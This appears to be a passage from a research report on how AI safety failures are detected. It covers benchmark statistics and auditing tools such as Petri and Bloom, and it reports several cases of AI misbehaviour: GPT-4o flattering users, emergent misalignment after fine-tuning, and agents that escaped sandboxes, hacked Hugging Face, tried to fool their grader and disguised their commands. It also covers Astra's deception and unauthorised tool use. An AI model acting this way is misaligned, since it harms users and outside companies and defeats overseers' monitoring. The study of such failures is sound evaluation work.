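A shared scoring format can predict the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a judge model, and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between judge models and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept disappeared.

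I would put less weight on that second result, because format and concept overlap heavily in this sample.

Judge models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, so the benchmarks graded by judge models are nearly the same set as the refusal benchmarks. But the one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, supports the team's interpretation, because its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

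### A new test or a bad one

A new benchmark can look invalid because it measures something the old ones don't. But builders can't ignore weak or negative correlations with the old ones, because a badly made benchmark can produce them too.

Tests of over-refusal show the problem. These tests use harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and a model fails by refusing to answer. Researchers introduced them because refusal tests could not detect excessive caution. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of -0.42 between refusal and over-refusal tests, with both scored so that higher is better. A builder who required a new safety test to agree with existing ones would have rejected every over-refusal test, even though a chatbot is plainly failing if it won't tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous.

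Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a stronger version of the same pattern. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test, had correlations between -0.67 and -0.77 with scores on two refusal tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attributed this to a single trait, strictness, which raises scores on refusal tests and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues instead concluded that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits. The difference may be partly technical, because the shared-trait model that Desai and colleagues used assumes that a higher trait value helps on every item, so it fits two opposed tests badly even if both depend on the same tendency. On either reading, someone had to judge that refusing harmless questions is a failure, because the correlation could not establish that.

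Several kinds of further evidence help to separate a new test from a bad one. The cheapest is reliability. If two tests have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Suppose a new test measures nearly the same thing as an old one, with a true correlation of 0.8, but the new test's reliability is only 0.2 and the old one's is 0.9. The observed correlation would be about 0.34, so the new test may seem to measure something new when it is just noisy. Running it twice, or comparing two halves of its items, would reveal the low reliability. Noise can't explain a correlation of -0.7, but a grading program that swapped passes and fails could.

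A second test of the same idea, built by other people, is better evidence. In the item-level analysis by Desai and colleagues, three over-refusal tests fitted a single shared trait well. However, all three used the same format, which also produces agreement, so a second test should ideally use a different one. The same judge model graded all three, but replacing it with another barely changed the results. A newly noticed failure won't have a second test yet.

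Builders can also change a model deliberately and see whether its score changes as expected. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed some models to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench item. The models' estimated tendency to refuse rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to about 84%. The same instruction should lower the score on a sound over-refusal test, and a builder can record that prediction before running the test. Such an experiment comes close to meeting Borsboom's condition that differences in the attribute should cause differences in the scores. Builders still need to read a sample of the transcripts, because an instruction can change several behaviours at once.

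### What the HarmBench total hides

Stewart and colleagues chose HarmBench partly because three other sets of harmful requests in HELM's safety suite had too few failures to analyse. Those sets had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% for HarmBench. The team took results from 81 models on 398 of HarmBench's 400 items and hid a fifth of the responses. They then fitted each version of item response theory to the rest and used it to predict the hidden responses. They repeated this with five random splits.

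They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Predicting an even chance every time gives 0.693, and predicting the overall pass rate every time gives about 0.634.

| Version | Hidden traits | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic one-trait | 1 | 0.470 |
| One-trait, equal discrimination | 1 | 0.330 |
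| Best one-trait, with a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two traits, no item labels | 2 | 0.287 |
| Three traits, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, by subject | 7 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the evidence against a single trait. The equal-discrimination version predicted much better than the basic one, even though it is a special case of it. The basic version's poor result therefore probably comes from estimating too many item properties from too few models. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, a smaller gap but one that appeared in all five splits.

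Copyright requests differ from the other two types, direct and scenario requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still did better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The estimated correlation between the direct and scenario traits was 0.785. Most of the remaining items may therefore reflect closely related tendencies.

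A single total hides these differences because different combinations of passes can add up to the same number. Suppose one model refuses 190 of the 199 direct requests, 77 of the 99 scenario requests and none of the 100 copyright requests. Another refuses 110, 57 and 100 respectively. Both pass 267 items, or 67%, but the first refuses 95% of the direct requests and the second only 55%, which matters a great deal to a buyer worried about bomb-making instructions.

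The total score can also make developers look misleadingly different. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar estimated tendencies to refuse. When they estimated a single trait for each model, the two companies' models still performed differently on 13 items. When they estimated a separate trait for each of the three types of request, the models differed on only one. This fits the idea that the total mixed several behaviours, but the separate traits were estimated from the same items and could have hidden real differences between the companies.

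HarmBench had already labelled the three types of request, so the three-trait result confirms that known categories matter. The two-trait version without labels is closer to a discovery, because it used only the passes and fails to show that one trait was too few. Adding more unlabelled traits, up to ten, hardly improved the predictions, and the method did not show what the unlabelled traits were.

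### Too few models

Educational testers often have data on thousands of pupils, whereas Stewart and colleagues had 81 models, many of them closely related and from the same developers. Adding items would not make up for having so few models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding items alone improves estimates of the models' traits but does little for estimates of the items' properties.

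Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable such estimates can be. They split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. With an uncorrected fit, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half on one benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. With a fit that restrained extreme values, they kept 68% and 76%.

Small samples can also create patterns that aren't there. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes an apparent trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents that vanished when the comparison covered a full panel of 18 models. Even 18 models is a small sample. With that many, two unrelated tests would show a positive or negative correlation stronger than about 0.47 one time in twenty. And 48 benchmarks make 1,128 pairs, so dozens of pairs would cross a one-in-twenty threshold by chance.

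Studies also disagree about how many traits there are. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that a single trait largely explained refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that 37 alignment behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, form one general factor. If that holds up, it strengthens the earlier argument that failures share causes. But the number of traits depends on the items and models studied. One trait may be enough to explain responses to similar requests, while adding copyright requests can introduce a second.

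Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two traits in eight safety benchmarks and settled on three. They named the third "contextual harm" based on the two benchmarks that defined it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, although AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests. These were the only two of the eight graded by a program that matched text, so the third trait may partly reflect the grading method. The team warns that its names summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs.

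### From a pattern to a failure

A pattern in the scores that known traits don't explain is evidence that an unnamed factor separates models on the existing items. The factor might be a dangerous tendency, a difference in training data or a quirk of the grader. To find out which, someone has to read the responses whose scores the known traits predict worst. This is a much better use of an expert's time than reading a random sample, because the unexplained results are concentrated in those responses.

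The same approach can pick out a single unusual model. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and fails is, given its estimated trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested one by instructing models to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench items. The statistic flagged 90% of runs in which the caution applied to one category of harm and 97% of runs in which a particular phrase triggered it. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one.

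A statistic like this could sometimes expose a failure that the criteria miss. Refusal tests count an empty reply as a pass, so a chatbot that gave empty replies on certain topics would pass some hard items while failing easier ones. That pattern might look odd, and anyone who opened the transcripts would see the empty replies. But the threshold in this study also flags 10% of normal models. If one model in 100 had a hidden problem and the statistic caught it 95% of the time, only about 1 flag in 11 would be correct. The planted behaviour was also simple, and the team did not test models trained to avoid detection.

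A failure that every model shares leaves no pattern in the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that tests correlate only when their items produce enough variation among the test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models got the same result, as is standard, because such items can't distinguish between models. If every chatbot flattered its users in the same way, this step would remove an item that tested for flattery.

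These methods also can't detect behaviour that the items never provoke. Chatbots A and B from the earlier example would have identical rows in the grid, because none of the items lasts several weeks.

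## How were recent unexpected failures found?

This section compares four recent cases by what people already knew about the behaviour, which tests they had, who noticed the failure and how, and whether the weak point was elicitation, recording or recognition. In three cases, the tests missed the failure and it surprised the people involved. In the fourth, internal tests caught familiar problems before release.

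### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In an invented example, a user writes "one bad meeting and im done, handing in my notice tonight", and the chatbot praises their courage without asking how they will pay the rent.

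The update had passed several checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test items for chat personality and for skills such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations mainly covered harm by malicious users, but also high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The small group seemed to like it.

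Before OpenAI launched the update, experienced staff talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable metrics and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

Over the next two days, the company watched how people used the model and read their feedback. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

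Sycophancy was already a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and Perez and colleagues had earlier found flattering agreement in language models. A panel of experts asked that March to list ways a chatbot could fail would very probably have included sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it.

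Elicitation probably worked at least in part, since testers and A/B users had ordinary conversations with the model and something in them seemed odd to the testers. Recognition was the main weakness. The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people who enjoy flattery may well give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI had also added these ratings to the update's training as a reward signal, which is a score the model is trained to increase. If a developer trains a model to earn users' approval and then tests whether users approve, a good result is weak evidence that the approval was deserved.

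OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It later said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but did not test it for sycophancy.

The testers' remark is easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural problem and testers call 80% of those "slightly off". If they also say this of 10% of sound updates, the remark raises the chance of a problem to about 30%. If they say it of half the sound updates, the chance is only about 8%. Under the earlier rule, which treated a missed failure as ten times as bad as a false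 alarm, the threshold for acting was about 9%. Whether the remark justifies a delay could therefore depend on how often testers say it of sound updates, which a developer could easily record.

The case also shows that detection isn't enough, since some testers had noticed part of the problem before launch but OpenAI gave more weight to quantitative results. It has since promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

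### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a less predictable failure by training models on deliberately flawed data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a small, specialised set of 6,000 coding examples in which the reply contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about other subjects.

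On eight open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (answers that go against what its developers and users want) about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions. Any rate above zero was surprising, because nothing in the training examples concerned enslaving anyone.

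A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the replies deceived nobody. This suggests that the models learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Another control model, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted many of them, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most. A refusal benchmark could therefore have made the insecure-code model look fairly safe. In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model misbehaved broadly only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

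To check whether experts could have predicted this, the team asked researchers before publication to rate how surprising each of a list of possible results would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. That is better evidence of novelty than the team's own surprise, though rating a result someone has described is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

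The difficulty was in eliciting the failure, not recognizing it. Nobody had an obvious reason to ask a model about society or philosophy after training it to write insecure code. A developer would naturally test its code, find the security flaws and think the problem ended there. But anyone can see that an answer calling for human enslavement is bad, and ordinary criteria for harmful content would flag it.

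Later work found the effect in more settings. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models, including much smaller ones, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, which arises in ordinary training. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Models that learned to do this on Anthropic's coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts then made them behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks by running programs and using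 other tools. A benchmark made up only of conversations would not have detected this remaining misbehaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" across evaluation questions, so the chance of finding it depends heavily on what the tester asks. They also tried to train the narrow skill without the misalignment, but changing the learning schedule produced no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

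One of their results could eventually help with elicitation. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. These activations helped predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning. If the result holds up, a developer could use it to choose which questions to ask first. But someone would still have to suspect that the fine-tuning might cause problems outside its subject.

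### Agents that broke out of a security test

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

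According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), engineers had tested the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the agents worked, and expected them to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got around them using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also expected agents with separate tasks to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

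Problems with the benchmark's tasks contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were unintentionally impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to increasingly risky methods instead.

ExploitGym therefore elicited a serious failure that its score was not designed to measure. The version OpenAI used checked whether an agent had submitted the right answer, and most of the agents had already got it by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores. For this benchmark, the attack was a failure of the third degree. Any security engineer who saw it would have recognised it as a failure, but someone who saw only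 the scores could not have told which agents had attacked another company.

Parts of the behaviour were familiar. AI researchers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and OpenAI had designed its network controls with unauthorised internet access in mind. The scale of the behaviour and the cooperation between agents were more surprising. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five mistaken assumptions she held when she began investigating. For example, she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, and that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. She already knew that the break-in had happened, so experts asked to imagine such an incident in advance would probably have got even more wrong. However, this is one person's recollection, written after she learned the facts.

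The incident became known slowly. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes what Hugging Face knew at first.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board |
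| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July |
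| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in, but did not know which model was behind it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | By 20 July, OpenAI had found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced |

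The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew it was involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's lack of awareness among the main findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Outsiders would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless to judge how bad a mistake that was. But the responders on 27 June had more than a vague alert, because they had already found the message board.

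Recognition was therefore partial, and it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Even after OpenAI knew what had happened, it first treated the incident primarily as a security issue, and later came to see misaligned behaviour as the cause, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The agents' motive is still in dispute. OpenAI emphasises their attempts to look up solutions, which would make this an extreme case of ordinary cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who accepted only OpenAI's explanation might protect the answers but not the scorer.

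Recording was better but incomplete. OpenAI had the agents' messages and transcripts, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works). It also had automatic monitors that read this reasoning, but had not switched them on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after learning what to look for.

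Some of the records were also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agent at some point disguised which command it was running. All the examples they saw were small in scale, but the system under test was still interfering with its own record, whereas the formula for detection treats recording as an engineering problem.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI and covered mainly 7 to 13 July, so their findings reveal little about the earlier warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to help read more than a thousand very long transcripts.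 Their broad findings are fairly secure because they match OpenAI's own account, but the exact counts are less certain.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold. This is good for users, but testers who used only the normal product settings could easily have concluded that the model never compromised infrastructure. For example, if a model misbehaved in 1 in 100 independent runs under research conditions, a thousand runs would almost certainly reveal it. If the product settings reduced that rate to 1 in 10,000, a thousand runs would have less than a 10% chance of revealing it.

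Even when a failure is detected quickly, the response can be slow. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that the state's attorney general filed in November 2026. The complaint, whose claims no court has tested, alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

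### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", meaning it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

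OpenAI already had names and tests for both problems. It could also compare the results with the previous model's, which helps because a developer may not know what rate of deception is acceptable but can see that the rate has risen. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carries an interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in these two areas but improved in others, including "model laziness". She described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. A single average over these tests, like the HarmBench total, could have hidden the regressions.

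The decision also differs from the one in April 2025, when OpenAI used its evaluations of deception mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. By September 2026, poor results on deception were part of the reason OpenAI withheld a major model. This fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. The Hugging Face incident may also have made the company take scope more seriously, since its plans afterward included training models to stay within their original task and permissions.

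OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the release followed work on stronger safeguards. The release shows that OpenAI was satisfied, but outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to check whether the two problems were gone.

Astra is a good example of what benchmarks are best at, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's tests could find a new kind of failure.

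### Why the cases give no detection rate

Internal tests caught the failure before release in only one of these four cases, but that proportion may not hold for failures in general. The cases exclude failures that nobody has noticed, and most failures that tests catch never become news because the developer usually fixes the problem and releases the model without mentioning it. Mint calls the Astra decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

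Two imaginary developers with 100 failures each show how a public record can mislead. The first developer's tests catch 90 failures, and it publicises 6 of those. Of the 10 its tests miss, 6 later become public. The second developer's tests catch only 30, and it also publicises 6. Of the 70 its tests miss, 6 become public and nobody notices the rest. Both public records show 6 failures caught and 6 missed, although the first developer's tests catch three times as many failures.

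The bias can make testing look worse than it is, because dramatic misses get more publicity. It can also make testing look better than it is, because failures that nobody has recognised, including all those of the fourth degree, are left out.

Companies also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI features in three of the four cases and made the model in the fourth, but this partly reflects how much it has published. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Even OpenAI's public record may be far from complete. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, which would at least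 give researchers a better sample.

The table below compares cases to show how detection can fail. They are weaker evidence of how often it fails, but one well-documented case is enough to show that an approved benchmark can trigger a failure without scoring it, or that a company can launch a model despite its testers' doubts.

| Case | Already known? | Tests in place | Who noticed, and how | Main weak point |
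|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Yes, and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it | Offline and safety evaluations, expert testing and an A/B test, but no release test for sycophancy | Some testers sensed a problem before launch; OpenAI confirmed it from use and feedback within days | Recognition, then the decision to launch |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | The harmful answers were familiar, but their cause surprised researchers | Tests of code and refusal, which gave no reason to ask about other subjects | Researchers asked a fine-tuned model questions unrelated to its training | Elicitation |
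| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Cheating and unauthorised internet access were; cooperation on this scale was a surprise | A benchmark of hacking ability, network alerts, and reasoning monitors that were not running | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Recognition and response, with gaps in recording |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Alignment tests that covered deception and scope, with the previous model for comparison | OpenAI's researchers, through internal tests before release | None for these two problems |

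## How do automated searches look for new failures?

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model trained on insecure code about unrelated subjects. There are too many combinations of training data and question topics to try by hand, so researchers now have language models invent and run many of the tests.

Most of these automated searches follow the same loop. Someone chooses a starting point, such as a benchmark question or a short description of a scenario. A language model turns it into a test, the system under test responds, and a grader scores the response. The score determines what the search tries next, whereas a benchmark's items stay the same whatever the results. Afterwards, software groups similar findings and people read some of them.

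Suppose a search of this kind started with ordinary requests for the email assistant from the earlier example to tidy a mailbox. The search could vary how full the mailbox was, get a slightly odd reply when it was nearly full, and try fuller mailboxes until the assistant deleted a message. But this works only if the grader gives the odd reply a higher score. A grader that checked only for threatening messages would score every reply the same, so nothing would direct the search toward fuller mailboxes. When a search depends on its grader for direction, a grader that is poor at recognizing a failure therefore also makes the search less likely to elicit it.

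An early approach, from Perez and colleagues in 2022, lacked this feedback. Language models wrote the test questions, but people chose which behaviours to test, and the answer to one question did not affect the next.

### An auditor that talks to the target

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, converses with the model under test, the target. A researcher starts it with a seed instruction, usually a few sentences describing a situation to try. The first release included 111 of these. One tells the auditor to play a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. In another, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth-management firm and leaves a file revealing that the target will soon be told to favour high-risk investments for every client. A third tells the auditor to try to make the target misbehave while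 communicating only in up and down arrows.

The auditor writes the target's standing instructions and the user's messages, invents tools such as an email account, and makes up the results those tools return. If one approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then picks out quotations from the transcript and scores it on 36 default dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones.

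Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. Each target took part in 555 conversations (111 seeds with five auditors) and received 2,775 scores (five judges per conversation). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because each averages results from many seeds that were not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family, which is a reason to use several judges when a developer compares its own models with its rivals'.

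One of the 36 dimensions, "misaligned behavior", is a catch-all for anything concerning. It works like the extra box suggested earlier for rating forms, giving Petri some chance of flagging a failure of the third degree, which more specific criteria would miss. But Anthropic found this dimension one of the hardest to calibrate. Judges sometimes called a transcript misaligned even when the rubric explicitly ruled that out. Adding vaguer dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped.

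The results depend heavily on the seeds. Anthropic found that the models of late 2025 were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch, and that Petri worked best with specific instructions. Models did better at turning one seed into a set of similar ones, which helps researchers explore an idea thoroughly once someone has come up with it.

An auditor can also cause the failure it is supposed to find. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that then contacted the authorities may only have been following the auditor's suggestion. Anthropic revised the auditor's instructions to reduce this problem, but says the balance between pushing too hard and giving up too early is still imperfect.

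### Making the tests more realistic

Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which makes Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies: more realistic seeds, and a classifier that has the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. Together, they reduced how often Claude models showed test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. Anthropic developed the remedies by looking at suspicions that models stated in their reasoning, and has no concrete evidence of how much the remedies reduce unstated suspicions.

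More realistic tests can also elicit fewer failures. With both remedies in place, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was probably because some models hadn't noticed the opportunity to misbehave, which the revised seeds placed later in the conversation and surrounded with mundane material.

This could mislead a tester. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target behaves naturally in 50% of the original conversations and comes across the bait in 90% of them. If these are independent, 45% of the conversations are a fair test. More realism might raise natural behaviour to 75% of conversations but lower encounters with the bait to 50%, leaving only 37.5% as a fair test. The target would appear to have improved even though its behaviour had not changed. Testers could avoid this mistake by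 recording whether the target ever opened the relevant file or email, and counting only the conversations in which it did.

Petri 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic says its seed writers spend most of their time brainstorming, and draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They include ideas that are not immediately plausible, which should make the list less conservative than one that needs a panel's approval. They then drop drafts that seem redundant or uninformative. Anthropic suggests sometimes trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This quickly shows whether a seed can work, but keeping only the seeds that succeed would select for failures that older models already had.

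Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit it does not control, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. Outside control could make the standard seeds more varied, but only if people with different ideas contribute to them.

### Measuring a behaviour once somebody has named it

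A single transcript shows that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that estimates how often a behaviour occurs and how severe it is. The researcher has to specify the behaviour. One agent interprets the description and any example transcripts, and another generates scenarios (Rubinlake, *Bloom Assess*). Bloom then holds multi-turn conversations with the target model and scores how often the behaviour appears (Gend, *Anthropic Bloom*).

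Gupta and colleagues released Bloom results for 16 models on four behaviours. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists these as delusional sycophancy, sabotage over a long task when instructed, self-preservation, and a model's bias in favour of itself. The results correlated strongly with labels the team had assigned by hand, and reliably separated ordinary models from ones the team had deliberately made to misbehave. A later section examines this second kind of test.

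Both checks are good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour described to it, but not that it would notice a different one. If a researcher asked it to test for self-preservation and the target model instead began to isolate a lonely user, nothing in the description would lead the grader to mark the conversation down.

Bloom does address a different weakness of benchmarks. Anthropic points out that published tests can end up in the training data of new models, which makes a good score mean less. Bloom reduces this risk by writing new scenarios, which a model can't have memorised in training. But the description of the behaviour that Bloom tests for can still go out of date, as experts' harm categories do.

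### A search over test questions

Petri and Bloom rely on judgements about open-ended behaviour, on which even experts often disagree. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by searching only for questions with a checkable answer.

ProbeLLM starts with benchmark questions that the target model got wrong. GPT-5.2 then uses web search and a Python interpreter to write new questions, and produces a reference answer for each. In a "micro" step, it changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, to see whether the error recurs. In a "macro" step, it sees a representative set of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. The target model answers each new question, and a judge model compares that answer with the reference.

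To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Every question is a point on a branching tree, and the questions derived from it are its children. When the search reaches a question $u$, it gives each child $v$ a priority:

$$\text{priority}(v) = \hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

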